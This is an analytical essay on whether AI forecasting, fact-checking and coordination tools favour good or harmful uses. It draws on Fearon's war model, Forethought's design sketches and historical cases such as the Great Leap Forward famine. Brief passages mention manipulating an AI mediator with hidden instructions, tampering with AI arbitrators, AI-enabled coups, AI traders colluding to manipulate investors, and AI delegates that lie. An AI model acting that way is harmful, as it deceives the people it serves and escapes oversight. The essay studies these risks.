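Peace terms between well-informed countries reflect their relative strength. A country with a 90% chance of winning can insist on at least 70 of the 100. The weaker country could expect only 10 − 20 = −10 from fighting, so it would rather give up everything than go to war. In Fearon's model, when one side can seize what it wants and leave the other to accept or fight, it takes as much as the other will give up without fighting, which here is the whole territory.

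This is much better than a war in terms of lives and money. It is harder to call it a good result if the territory belonged to the weaker country and the people living there did not want to be ruled by their neighbour. In that case, the forecast prevented the destruction but also helped the stronger country take the land with smaller losses.

Even complete agreement about the odds may not bring peace. Fearon's other main explanation for war is that countries can't always commit to keeping a deal. Suppose the two countries will divide 100 this year and another 100 next year, and the winner of a war this year takes both. One country is in decline, with a 70% chance of winning now but only 20% next year. Attacking now is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to it. If it waits, next year's war will be worth 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0, so its rival can take all of next year's 100. Even if the rival gives up all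 of this year's 100, the declining country does better by attacking.

Both countries would prefer a binding agreement that gives the declining country 65 each year and the rising one 35. The rising country would get 70 over the two years, compared with 40 from a war. But nothing would force the rising country to keep its promise once it is stronger.

Better forecasting can cause this kind of war. The declining country attacks because it correctly foresees its decline. If it had wrongly expected to keep its 70% chance, it would have expected at least 50 next year and settled for 70 now. Fearon thinks similar worries about Russia's growing army helped make German leaders willing to risk war in 1914.

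Coordination tools might do more than forecasters in such a case, but a tool that reports broken promises helps only if someone can punish the country that breaks them. Sometimes the rising country can give up in advance some of what would make it stronger. Fearon cites the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, so they had less reason to attack it.

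His model also treats each country as a single actor that bears the costs of its own wars. Fearon sets aside leaders who enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens bear the costs, although he considers them very important in practice. For such a leader, c in the formula can be negative. If one leader expected to gain 25 from the fighting itself, perhaps because it would keep him in office, and the other side would lose 20, a deal would be possible only if the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning added up to 0.95 or less. When they agree about the odds, those estimates add up to 1. A forecaster therefore couldn't prevent that war by getting them to agree, but it might make the war harder to start by showing citizens what they would lose.

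### Handling advanced AI

In their Forethought essay, Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt call for developing these tools faster to help people get through the arrival of advanced AI. Companies and governments might all prefer to develop AI slowly enough to be confident that it is safe, yet race because each expects the others to. Negotiation tools could help them find an alternative to racing, and AI inspectors could check that they kept to it. Forecasters could warn them of dangers early enough to prepare.

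Like the example of the chemical plant, this argument doesn't depend on shared values, because governments with very different values could all want to avoid losing control of AI. In its other essay, Forethought says that most decision-makers, including the leaders of the United States and China, would probably want to slow down if AI systems began improving AI very rapidly. It thinks a country that sped up would have trouble hiding it, so each country could cooperate for as long as the other did.

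Forethought also considers a deal in which China lets the United States develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in return for a share of the power and benefits. It argues that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. That is true if a government gains less from each extra slice, but one that valued every slice equally would be indifferent between the two. The argument therefore depends largely on whether leaders want a rich and secure country or want to dominate everyone else. 80,000 Hours is hopeful about this, and cites the engineer Eric Drexler's argument that the prospect of abundance should make rivals more willing to cooperate.

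Trust would be harder to arrange. Whoever promises to share power after building superintelligence has the same problem as Fearon's rising country, which can't make such a promise believable. Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep each other honest by punishing cheating, but Fearon notes that this fails when being cheated once may mean permanent elimination. Forethought makes the deal conditional on credible commitments and some way to verify compliance.

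Forethought suggests giving sufficiently reliable AI systems the power to enforce parts of a treaty. But it also warns that tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort others with credible threats, or lock in decisions before people are wise enough to make them. The case for AI inspectors and forecasters is stronger, since they would be useful even to governments that trusted nobody.

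### Wrongs that depend on false beliefs

So far the tools have helped people get what they already want. They might also weaken support for some injustices, because that support often depends on false factual beliefs. The philosopher Allen Buchanan has argued for years that ethics should pay more attention to the role of such beliefs. He calls the subject social moral epistemology, the study of how institutions and social practices help or hinder people in forming the true beliefs they need to act well.

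Buchanan (2009), in *Philosophy and public policy*, complains that practical ethics concentrates almost entirely on finding sound moral principles, which give little protection to people who have been misled about the facts. Most of us have to rely on teachers, officials and the news for most of what we know, and somebody who controls those sources can use our consciences to make us do harm. A man who would never attack his neighbours out of greed might do it if he heard on the radio, and believed, that they were planning a massacre. Buchanan wants people and institutions to develop habits that guard against being misled in this way.

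In the later paper *When Knowing What Is Just and Being Committed to Achieving It Is Not Enough*, Buchanan (2021) applies this idea to people who sincerely want justice. He argues that an injustice can persist because people overestimate how much progress society has already made or wrongly believe that further progress is impossible. Someone who greatly underestimates the effects of racism will see no need for a remedy, and someone who believes that every attempt to reduce poverty backfires will see no point in trying. Buchanan thinks this can happen even when these people understand justice correctly, are committed to it and have enough political influence to act. If so, a fact-checker or a good evidence review could do moral good without changing anyone's principles.

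In *Knowing What Justice Means and Being Committed to It*, the philosopher Rainer Forst (2021) doubts that facts and principles can be separated so neatly. He asks how well a person can understand justice, and how committed to it they can be, if they can't recognise a serious injustice in their own society. He gives the example of people who may know the law well but think that having a legal right is enough for justice, and ignore the conditions that stop others from using it. Forst says the same of people who think human nature rules out an equal society. He thinks they have a different idea of justice, and that it would be wrong to describe them as egalitarians who have made a factual mistake.

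Forst is persuasive about injustices in plain view, but many injustices are visible only in statistics. A judge who means to treat everyone equally may be unable to tell from her own cases that courts across the country give one group longer sentences for the same crimes. Some claims can also be tested even on a gloomy view of human nature. Researchers can find out, for example, whether cash payments to poor families make them stop working.

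A more general difficulty is that a false belief may be an excuse. The councillor who opposed the needle clinic may say that it would increase drug use, then find another objection when the evidence shows that it wouldn't. A government that wants a minority's land may call the minority dangerous, and it will still want the land after a fact-checker refutes the charge. In such cases the belief didn't produce the aim, so correcting the belief won't change the aim.

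Still, the government may use a story it knows is false as an excuse, but it needs soldiers and voters who believe the story and act on it. If the tools convinced them that it was false, the plan might fail for lack of help, even though the leaders were as greedy as before. This is probably the best reply Buchanan's defenders have, but it depends on whether the soldiers and voters would believe the correction, which experiments would need to test.

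Coercive eugenics seems to have involved both factual and moral errors. Buchanan uses it as a case study in *Institutions, Beliefs and Ethics*, and the philosopher Stephen Kershnar summarises him as blaming bad empirical work and a misunderstanding of rights. Better genetics would have corrected the empirical errors without teaching anyone that the state may not sterilise people against their will.

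Correcting false beliefs can also weaken good behaviour. A taxpayer who overestimates the chance of an audit may pay in full until an AI adviser tells him the true figure. The optimists' argument works only if bad behaviour depends on false beliefs more often than good behaviour does. That seems likely for persecution, which usually relies on false claims about its victims, but it is far from obvious for everyday honesty.

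### Helping institutions regardless of their aims

Lizka Vaintrob preferred helping institutions with good aims, or improving institutions' aims, but she also considered four reasons why helping everybody might turn out well. These reasons correspond roughly to different parts of the model of a society in the previous section.

Institutions' aims might already be good on average, which would make mean(a) positive. Vaintrob finds this plausible, partly because many institutions add to economic growth while pursuing private goals. The main obstacle to this view is her worry about a few very harmful institutions. She gives the farming industry and research that makes viruses more dangerous as possible examples, and says she has seen no analysis that would let her dismiss this worry.

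Better decision-making might also improve aims, so that a rises along with q. As an example, Vaintrob cites a framework by Marie Buhl and Tom Barnes for judging reforms to democracy. They scored making elected representatives reflect voters' preferences accurately at 8 out of 10, largely because this seemed to reduce the risk of authoritarianism and of war between great powers. Vaintrob sees no clear argument that technical improvements generally make aims better. Her example doesn't provide one either, because the voters in it want the same things as before, and a more accurate system would give them more factory farming if they wanted it.

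A third possibility is that competence benefits a whole society. A company that reviews its failures honestly may produce lessons others can use, and a government with less red tape is easier for voters to understand and hold to account. Vaintrob thinks this could be important but finds it too vague to rely on. Fearon's account makes part of it more precise. Two countries that avoid a war save 40 between them whatever their aims, and a model that adds up actors one at a time leaves out that gain. The saving also benefits everyone else, unless the countries spend it on something worse.

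Finally, well-meaning institutions might adopt new tools sooner or use them better, which would make the covariance positive. Vaintrob rejects this based on the institutions she knows, and concludes that developers who want decent institutions to get the tools will have to arrange it themselves. In a later essay, she and Cotton-Barratt are more enthusiastic about building tools, but they choose particular ones for a particular danger. They recommend that perhaps 30% of the people working to prevent existential catastrophes (those that would end humanity or permanently ruin its future) focus on speeding up useful AI applications. 80,000 Hours is less sure, and for now would like to see a few hundred people working on tools for better decisions.

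## The argument for building only tools that favour good uses

People who take the middle position think that some AI tools for reasoning and coordination do good and others do harm, and that developers can often tell which in advance. They conclude that developers should judge each tool separately. For example, a developer can build a fact-checker that corrects rumours about a minority without also building a secure channel that helps companies fix prices.

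### Tools that favour the truth

The blogger Scott Alexander supplied much of the vocabulary for this argument in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017). LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* defines an asymmetric weapon as one that is inherently more powerful for one side of a conflict than for the other. A gun is symmetric because it works equally well for both sides. Alexander argued that logical debate is asymmetric and favours the good side, at least in ideal conditions. He was responding to the journalist Tim Harford, who had written pessimistically about how little facts do to change people's minds.

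Scientific replication shows how strongly a method can favour true claims over false ones. A researcher who tests 20 false ideas, each with a 5% chance of looking true by luck, has a 64% chance of at least one apparent success. If another team repeats the experiment, the false result has only a 5% chance of passing again, while a true one might have an 80% chance. If one in five published results were true, four in five of those that passed replication would be true. An advertisement that persuades 30% of viewers whether or not its claim is true gives true claims no such advantage.

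Carl Shulman applied this idea to power in his July 2020 comment on Aird and Shovelain's essay. He worried that "power" suggests something its holder can use for any purpose, when many resources help only with particular goals. Under strict scientific norms, researchers gain prestige by getting real results but find it hard to use that prestige to promote bogus ones. GiveWell, an organisation that recommends charities, may become very influential among donors, but it couldn't get most of them to give to a charity that had failed in large randomised trials.

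Betting works similarly. Suppose two people bet 10 each at even odds on an event that has a 60% chance of happening. The one who bets on it gains 2 on average, so over many bets, money moves to the people with more accurate beliefs. If they become careless, they lose it again. Shulman concluded that people who want to do good should give special weight to tools like science, debate and betting, whereas selfish people have more reason to want power they can use for anything. The researcher Stefan Schubert replied that instead of picking out good and intelligent people and giving them power, one could create institutions and norms that help anyone do good.

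Shulman also mentions democracy, which gives power to people who can win elections but limits them to what voters will accept. Such a constraint is only as good as whatever enforces it, so if most voters want to persecute a minority, democracy will help politicians who promise to do it. *Asymmetric institution*, a short wiki entry that cites Shulman, adds that these institutions can become corrupt and that their prestige can spread to subjects outside their expertise. For example, people may listen respectfully to a prize-winning chemist on tax policy, where experiments won't expose her mistakes.

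### Helping good institutions, or improving aims and competence together

Vaintrob uses her formula for the benefit an institution does to derive two acceptable ways to improve decisions. The first is to give better methods only to institutions whose aims are already good, such as an effective charity or a public body that does useful research. In the hypothetical country with the militia, raising only the elected government's decision quality by 0.5 would add 0.1 to the total benefit, compared with 0.035 if everyone improved equally.

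The second is for work that reaches institutions of every kind. Such work should improve their aims as well as their competence, by enough that the harm from any bad institutions it strengthens doesn't outweigh the good it does elsewhere. If a tool makes a harmful institution 50% more effective, the institution's aims must become a third less harmful to keep the damage the same. Adding a page about ethics to a planning tool is unlikely to achieve that. Vaintrob's examples include research on systems of cooperation and the promotion of evidence-based decisions. She also includes theoretical work on making charities more effective, though that seems to fit because it is useful mainly to charities, not because it improves institutions' aims.

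Vaintrob says that developers who make a tool without choosing its users should probably make an asymmetric one, meaning one that is easier to use for the common good than against it. She also considers sabotaging harmful institutions, for instance by burdening them with pointless bureaucracy, but thinks this would probably do more harm than good.

### Defence-favoured coordination tools

In its 2026 design sketches, Forethought tries to be similarly selective about coordination tools. It thinks speeding up all of them would be risky and wants developers to concentrate on "defence-favoured" ones, roughly those that do more to protect people than to help anyone exploit them.

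Whether a coordination tool favours good uses depends largely on how much secrecy it allows. Forethought prefers transparent facilitation, in which group members can inspect how an AI mediator reaches its proposals and catch anyone who lies to it or tries to manipulate it with hidden instructions. Companies that want to fix prices would gain little from a process that left a public record, but confidential negotiation could help them, as well as criminal gangs and people planning a coup.

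Such people often struggle even to find each other. Suppose an officer needs ten colleagues for a coup, and each one he approaches has a 10% chance of reporting him. There is about a 65% chance that at least one will. With a confidential mediator, each officer could privately offer to join if enough others did, and the mediator would reveal the offers only if there were enough of them. This would remove most of the risk of exposure that now discourages plotters.

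However, a "transparent" facilitator can be open to everyone in the room and still closed to the public, which would suit a cartel. Forethought's version also includes private conversations with each participant. A facilitator is safest when the people a decision affects can see how the group reached it.

Another of Forethought's tools would search people's messages and profiles to find others they might want to work with. If many people can see this data, governments and companies can use it for surveillance, but if nobody can, criminals can use the tool to meet. Forethought suggests filters on who sees what, but says it doesn't know how best to handle the problem. In the tool's favour, it may help thousands of strangers harmed by the same product more than it helps small cliques, whose members already find each other fairly easily.

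An oversight tool would compare what institutions tell the public with their own records. Forethought's example is the British Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted hundreds of people because of faults in its Horizon computer system. An AI reviewer with access to the internal records might have noticed the inconsistency much earlier, without publishing the records. This tool is asymmetric in roughly Shulman's sense, because an honest institution has less to fear from it. But every large organisation makes mistakes, and an opponent could use a list of ordinary errors to ruin a decent organisation.

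#### Finding weaknesses in constitutions and charters

Forethought's "charter tech" would read the rules of a country, company or club, predict how people might abuse them, and propose safer wording. For example, a constitution might let the president postpone elections during an emergency unless parliament objects, and also let the president decide when parliament meets. A tool that found this loophole would be equally useful for closing or exploiting it.

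If only the president's office has the tool, nobody else may notice the danger until the election has been cancelled. Forethought therefore thinks charter tech could do great good if it is transparent and many people have it. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* similarly warns that a few people might gain exclusive access to AI abilities useful for seizing power.

Wide access may still not be enough, because a president can exploit a loophole in a day, while amending a constitution can take years. The tool should be safer when people are still drafting the rules and can fix a loophole just by adding a line. Forethought expects people to make many important decisions about governance in a short time as AI advances, so there may be plenty of new rules to check.

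#### Why Forethought would go ahead

Forethought lists three main harms from coordination tools. Large companies, including AI companies, might collude against everyone else, and a small group might plot a coup. The third, less obvious harm is that a bad reputation might matter less. People now have a reason to be decent because others avoid cheats, but AI arbitrators and monitors could make it safe to deal with anyone. Some of the biggest gains might also go to people who can't use existing institutions. A drug gang can't sue a supplier, so private AI arbitration would give it a way to settle disputes, which law-abiding companies already have. It would also help a tenant who can't afford a lawyer.

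Forethought has three reasons for going ahead anyway. The benefits could be very large and might include helping the rest of society organise against these harms. Someone will almost certainly build the tools in any case, so careful developers can influence which versions appear and who gets them. Finally, some uses seem safe enough to support now, such as transparent facilitation and charter tech that many people have access to.

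The last reason is the most convincing, though it supports only the tools it names. The first reason assumes that people in danger will organise as effectively as those who threaten them. They would have a strong motive to do so, but they must first discover the plan. Checking whether a proposal concentrates power is often easier than devising one that does, so defenders have an advantage when proposals are public. They lose much of that advantage if a plotter can hide the proposal or disguise what it does.

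Forethought says it is an open question whether the benefits outweigh the harms overall. It isn't confident about which tools are best and has seen no convincing analysis from anyone else. In the discussion afterwards, readers worried that if every negotiation system relied on the same AI model, any bias in that model would affect all of them. They also worried that someone might gain a great deal of control by tampering with the AI systems that arbitrate, monitor and negotiate for everybody. One of the proposal's authors shared the concern about tampering, but thought many of the tools could work with AI not much stronger than today's. People could also run older, cheaper models alongside the main one and investigate when the outputs differed.

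### Objections to choosing among tools

A tool can favour truth without favouring good aims. In the bread-price case, the police need accurate beliefs about where protests will start as much as the relief agency does. A gang that predicts events well can win bets and spend the money on weapons.

Defenders of asymmetric tools can reply that many harmful plans, such as persecuting a minority, also need other people to believe something false. A public fact-checker threatens such a plan, while a private forecaster might help its leaders carry it out. So it matters whether a tool informs everybody or only the customer. The reply doesn't cover every harmful plan, since a poacher who learns where the elephants are doesn't need to deceive anyone. But a rule against every tool that someone could misuse would exclude nearly all useful ones. A more sensible test is whether a tool is as useful for bad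 purposes as for good ones.

#### Who decides which aims are good

Helping only good institutions requires somebody to decide which ones are good. Vaintrob describes a survey in which 43 people commented on a proposed definition of this kind of work. The definition included bringing institutions closer to the values of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. A large majority of respondents disliked that part. The most common worry was that outsiders would be suspicious of people who wanted to align institutions with their own ideology. Several respondents thought the work should serve institutions' existing preferences.

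A small group of developers could be wrong about what is good, and nobody elected them. But serving existing preferences also has moral consequences, because it would mean helping the militia pursue its aims. Schubert's suggestion avoids some of the difficulty, since the developers of a fact-checker don't have to judge how virtuous its readers are. They still have to decide that a society with fewer false beliefs is better, but that is much easier to defend in public than a list of approved institutions. Forethought accepts that how one judges a shift in power depends partly on who one thinks should hold it.

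#### Copies without the safeguards

A developer could build a mediator that publishes every agreement, but someone else could copy it and remove that feature. A reader of Aird and Shovelain's essay proposed asking how easily a tool would spread from well-meaning people to malicious ones, as well as how useful it would be to each group. A tool that is safe in its original form may still spread easily to malicious people.

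Some safeguards are harder to remove because the tool is of little use without them. Anyone can copy the Community Notes software, but if a propagandist dropped the requirement for agreement across political lines, readers would lose the main reason to trust the notes. Criminals, however, would find a confidential mediator more useful without its public record.

A tool can still leave the hypothetical country better off after the militia copies it. If the tool was meant only for the government and improved its decision quality by 0.5, the militia would have to gain more than 0.625 from its copy before the country was worse off. That threshold falls to about 0.31 if the militia's competence does twice as much harm as assumed. If the copy could help someone cause an irreversible catastrophe, comparing average gains would be the wrong way to decide whether to build the tool.

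Competition can also weaken safeguards. Another reader of Forethought's proposal worried that someone with a scrupulously honest AI delegate would lose out to people who exaggerate or break their promises. Customers might then want delegates that lie. A co-author replied that an honest delegate could still keep secrets, and that its long record of honesty could make other people more willing to believe it. Such a record should help more in markets where people can check it than in a single negotiation with a stranger.

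#### If someone will build them anyway

Building only tools that favour good uses may have little effect if other developers build the rest. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that as AI automates research, anyone willing to spend enough on computing will be able to build strong epistemic tools quickly. If so, refusing to build a harmful tool would delay it only briefly.

This argument for building a safer version first depends on whether it would replace the dangerous one. Suppose a careless tool would do 10 units of harm a year, and a safer version would do 4 but arrive a year earlier. The early release adds 4 units of harm in that first year. If the safer tool then keeps the careless one off the market, it prevents 6 units a year and makes up for the added harm in eight months. But if malicious users switch to the careless version as soon as it appears, the early release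 only adds harm. The argument is therefore stronger for common standards, which people use because everyone else does, than for tools that work just as well in secret.

### Three tools compared

Some of these considerations conflict when applied to particular tools. Suppose a developer could build a public fact-checker that shows its sources, a forecasting service that privately answers customers' questions on any subject, or a confidential negotiation system.

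For the third, *LLMs as trusted mediators* proposes an untested design in which a language model runs in a secure area of a computer chip that even the computer's owner can't inspect. The parties approve the code and send their true positions in encrypted form. The model reports either the minimum terms of a possible deal or that there is none, then deletes what it received. When there are several parties, no one learns who blocked the deal. But a party might work out what the others would accept by repeatedly trying different limits, so the system would have to restrict repeated attempts.

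| | Public fact-checker | Forecasting service | Confidential negotiation system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it helps | Mainly people whose claims are true | Anyone with a plan | Parties who can make a deal |
| Who can adopt it | Anyone who trusts it | Mostly governments and companies at first | Parties with something to trade and a secure system |
| Effect on outsiders | Usually good | Good for shared dangers, often bad in contests | Very good or very bad, depending on the deal |
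| Effect on dangerous research | Small, if it checks only public debate | Could speed it up | Could slow it down or help people hide it |

The fact-checker does best overall. Even people who never read it benefit when their neighbours stop believing a dangerous rumour. Its main weakness is that it works only if people trust it, and a trusted tool attracts imitators. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* warns that malicious actors could use AI to disrupt efforts to work out what is true, and a government could easily run a fake fact-checker that approves its own lies. The fact-checker should also avoid some technical subjects. If it told readers which published methods for altering a virus worked, it would help dangerous research.

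The forecasting service is harder to judge. Forethought calls tools of this kind "double-edged swords" and guesses that they will do good overall, most likely if many people have them. But it expects the main users to be governments, companies and other organisations, partly because good forecasts may need a lot of computing. If spending more keeps improving the forecasts, rich users could outmanoeuvre everyone else. Even a public-spirited agency might adopt the service slowly, because someone inside has to risk their reputation on it.

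Governments want better forecasts. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of the research organisation RAND and Molly Hickman of Metaculus, combines forecasts from many people with scenario planning to improve "decision advantage", which is usually an advantage over somebody else. If two health ministries both foresee an epidemic, each is safer because the other is prepared, but a trader who foresees a price change often profits at another trader's expense. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research by Winston Wei Dou and Itay Goldstein on how well-informed AI traders could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise. A forecaster could also tell a laboratory which dangerous experiments are most likely to succeed, saving it years of failed ones.

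The conflict is sharpest for the negotiation system. It looks for deals that the parties like, and nobody in the negotiation represents outsiders, so it does badly on the test of what happens to them. Yet *LLMs as trusted mediators* suggests using it to help AI companies agree to slow down, which could protect everyone. A company could offer to pause some of its training if most of its rivals did too, without revealing how advanced its work was. Another system would have to check that the companies kept their word, and companies that do well by bluffing would have little reason to join.

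AI companies have already faced the same problem without such a system. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors because companies can use them to raise prices or limit supply. When AI companies sought an exemption for safety cooperation, Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) called the request a ruse and proposed its own way to structure safety talks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) considered whether the law should treat an agreement to slow down for safety as ordinary cooperation or as conduct that needs special protection. An agreement to delay new AI models could prevent a disaster, protect the companies' profits, or both, and outsiders can't tell which if they can't see the terms.

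A developer who required every tool to do well on all four tests would build the fact-checker but not the negotiation system. Leaving the negotiation system unbuilt would be a mistake if a race between AI companies is one of the greatest dangers and confidential talks are the only way to stop it. But someone who thinks the companies would mostly use the system to divide up the market should refuse to build it, even though it might also slow dangerous research.

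Changing the designs would remove part of the conflict. The negotiation system could keep each party's limits secret but publish any agreement they reached, or at least send it to a regulator. That disclosure would make the system much less attractive to a cartel, though it might also deter governments that can make concessions only in private. The forecasting service could publish its answers. In the bread-price case, the protesters would then know that the government expected them, and the relief agency would get the forecast free, though the government would still have it too.

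## How much harm comes from mistakes and how much from aims

If most harm comes from mistakes, as 80,000 Hours thinks, the people behind past disasters would have done less damage if they had known more and reasoned better, but they would have done more damage if most harm comes from bad or indifferent aims. We can't test this directly, but historians can often work out what the people responsible knew, what they wanted, and who would have acted differently with better information.

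### China's Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years and merge its farms into giant communes. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of 16.5 to 45 million deaths in the famine that followed.

The argument that this was a mistake starts with the harvest figures. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes how local officials competed to report miraculous yields. In June 1958 a commune in Henan claimed about 15 tonnes of wheat per hectare. By September officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tonnes of rice per hectare, more than 60 times what Chinese farms harvest today. All 22 provinces in the paper's data exaggerated their 1958 output, by between 13% and 308%. Beijing knew that some of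 this was false, but not how much. That November, the vice-premier in charge of agriculture allowed for exaggeration and still told Mao to expect 425 million tonnes, or 375 million at worst, when the real harvest was about 200 million.

Because leaders believed there was a surplus, they cut the area sown with grain by about 10% in 1959 and exported 4.16 million tonnes, more than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. Grain output fell by 15% that year. About 4 million people died in 1959 and 10 million in 1960.

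Fan and colleagues infer who knew about the famine from how each level of government moved grain. Beijing decided how much left each province, while provincial officials decided how much to sell back to hungry villages. By 1959 the provincial officials were selling more back where the famine was worse, so they must have known. Beijing didn't favour the worst-hit provinces until 1961. Deaths then fell to about 2 million, even though villages kept less grain per person than in any of the previous three years. Earlier relief could probably have saved millions.

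A government that knew about the famine and didn't care would have moved grain in the same way, so Fan and colleagues need separate reasons to think that Mao did not know. They point out that peasants were his base of support, that he eventually reversed most of his policies, and that in late 1960 he sent his own bodyguards to their home villages to find out what was happening.

The historian Frank Dikötter disagrees. In *Key Arguments*, a summary of his book on the famine, he calls the story of the mistaken harvest figures "largely a myth", at most partly true of autumn 1958. He cites a secret meeting in March 1959 at which Mao ordered the party to take up to a third of all grain and said it was "better to let half of the people die" so that the rest could eat their fill. Other scholars read this remark as a figure of speech about cancelling half of the planned industrial projects. But Dikötter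 also describes deaths that accurate harvest figures would not have prevented. He estimates that 2 to 3 million of the victims were tortured or beaten to death or buried alive, and says that local officials starved many others for being slow, outspoken or disliked.

Bernstein (2006), in *Mao Zedong and the Famine of 1959–1960*, places Mao's responsibility between mistake and intent. In late 1958 Mao condemned the overwork and hunger his campaign had caused, and recognised that officials were driving peasants so hard because they feared political punishment. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign at a party meeting. Mao responded by reviving it and hunting political enemies more harshly. Bernstein concludes that Mao should have known what would follow and wilfully ignored what he had learned.

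The false reports also had a political cause. In 1957 and 1958 the party branded nearly half a million people as "rightists", many of them officials, and sent them to labour camps or collective farms. *The Shadow Cost of State Violence* (He and Wu, 2025) compares about 1,400 counties and finds that where the purge had more victims, officials exaggerated harvests more and took more grain, and more people died. Mao got the loyalty he wanted, but from people too frightened to tell him the truth. Some of them had accurate figures. The head of the national statistics bureau advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their leaders but to keep the real numbers in case Beijing asked for them.

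Better information would have helped only if someone had been able to act on it. Meng and colleagues calculate that the countryside as a whole kept almost three times as much food as it needed to prevent mass death. The problem was how that food was distributed. Beijing set quotas in advance and took a larger share from productive regions. Suppose it expected 150 units of grain from a fertile region and took 70, and expected 100 from a poor region with the same population and took 20, intending to leave each with 80. If both harvests were 20% smaller than expected and the quotas stayed the same, the fertile region would keep 50 and the poor one 60. This fits the surprising fact that death rates were higher in regions that grew more food per person. Meng and colleagues estimate that these inflexible quotas account for 32–43% of the deaths.

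Fan and colleagues reply that the quotas were flexible in other years. After the floods of 1954, Beijing cut Hubei's quota from 1.95 to 1.5 million tonnes and sent the province grain. They think the system became rigid in 1959 and 1960 because Beijing didn't know that harvests had failed.

Accurate forecasts would probably have saved many lives in the winter of 1958, when Mao was still willing to hear that something had gone wrong. They would have helped much less after July 1959. An AI forecast based on official reports would have reproduced the officials' lies, and one based on satellite images would have shown Mao the same problems he had just punished his defence minister for pointing out.

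### Population registers in the occupied Netherlands

In the 1930s Dutch officials built a population register to track each resident from birth to death, hoping to simplify local administration and help social researchers. Germany invaded in 1940, and within a year J. L. Lentz, the head of the registration office, had adapted the system to make special registers of Jews and Roma. *The Dark Side of Numbers* (Seltzer and Anderson, 2001) argues that these registers and the matching identity cards played an important part in finding people for deportation to the death camps. About 73% of Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with 40% in Belgium and 25% in France.

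If Seltzer and Anderson are right, competent record-keeping made genocide worse, even though most of the record-keepers did not share the Nazis' aims. In the twentieth-century cases Seltzer and Anderson studied, including the American census office's help in interning Japanese Americans, the statisticians seem to have acted less from ideology than from professional zeal and a wish to advance their departments.

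Croes (2006), in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival*, doubts that the registers explain so much. The authorities registered Jews in the same way everywhere, and hardly anyone refused, yet survival ranged from 20% in the province of Drenthe to 56% in Zeeland. The Zeeland figure is based on only 174 Jews, but about 51% of the 3,802 in Utrecht survived. Seltzer and Anderson had also argued that Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate because they avoided registration. Croes finds that, across the country as a whole, German and Dutch Jews survived at similar rates.

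He gives more weight to the hunt for people in hiding. Roughly similar numbers of Jews hid in Belgium and the Netherlands, but the police and their helpers caught at least 12,000 in the Netherlands and at most 8,240 in Belgium. In Amsterdam, a group of 54 Dutch Nazis working for bounties caught about 8,370 Jews, some of them in hiding. Jews were also less likely to survive in towns where more of the local police were pro-German.

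Croes shows that registration did not doom people by itself, but accepts that it could make persecution easier. Because registration was the same throughout the Netherlands, it can't explain why death rates varied within the country, but it could help explain why the Dutch rate was higher than those in France and Belgium. The three countries also differed in other ways. For example, the SS had more influence over the occupation government in the Netherlands, and the French and Belgian authorities had less complete records. So nobody can say how many of the extra deaths the registers caused.

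Even on Croes's account, though, it is hard to find a mistake whose correction would have led the occupiers to kill fewer people. Nazi ideology rested on false beliefs about Jews, but a better list of addresses did not correct those beliefs. The police arrested more people when they had better information, whether from a register or an informer.

Dutch officials seem to have understood the danger of a population register well enough when it threatened people they felt responsible for. In December 1942 the Germans wanted to use the registers to conscript Dutch men for work in Germany. Karel Frederiks, the country's top interior official, forbade it at some risk to himself, according to *Afrekening met de 'Nederlandse paradox' in de Holocaust* ("Reckoning with the 'Dutch paradox' in the Holocaust") in the Dutch magazine Wynia's Week. By then the deportation of Jews had been under way for about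 half a year, and no registry official had protested the earlier registration of Jews.

Better information could have helped the victims. In Denmark, the country's leaders learned of German plans for a round-up and passed the warning on to Jews, most of whom escaped by boat. History News Network's *A Dutch Historian Explains Why Jews Fared Worse in the Netherlands* also credits the small number of people involved, the nearness of neutral Sweden and a German navy that did little to stop the boats. A warning helped less in Amsterdam, which had about 80,000 Jews and no friendly border nearby. Croes reports that from September 1942, about half of those called up for deportation there refused to appear. Many of them knew enough to hide but still needed a hiding place.

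### Record-keeping on slave plantations

Slave owners in the American South and the West Indies were often careful managers. From 1848 they could buy Thomas Affleck's *Cotton Plantation Record and Account Book*, a printed journal for tracking each enslaved person's productivity, among other things. Because the forms were identical, an owner could compare plantations and years. The historian Caitlin Rosenthal (2018), in *Accounting for Slavery*, describes how planters experimented with moving people from crop to crop, planned their meals and lodging, and combined rewards with the threat of brutal punishment. She argues that this kind of management flourished because of slavery, according to Harvard Magazine's *When Capital Trumps Labor*. Factory workers in the North could spoil an employer's records and experiments by quitting, which enslaved people couldn't do.

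*Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2008) uses the records of 142 plantations to show that the amount of cotton a person picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862. Olmstead and Rhode attribute most of the increase to new varieties of cotton, while some historians attribute it to greater violence. Rosenthal finds in the account books that owners tried new seeds and harsher discipline together.

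Some knowledge that served slave owners probably also helped the people they enslaved. An owner who learned that a better diet prevented disease had a financial reason to provide it, because a death cost him money. But if he saw from his records that people picked more cotton under threat of whipping, he had a reason to threaten them. Both kinds of knowledge helped him get more cotton from people he had no intention of freeing, and higher profits gave him more reason to keep them enslaved.

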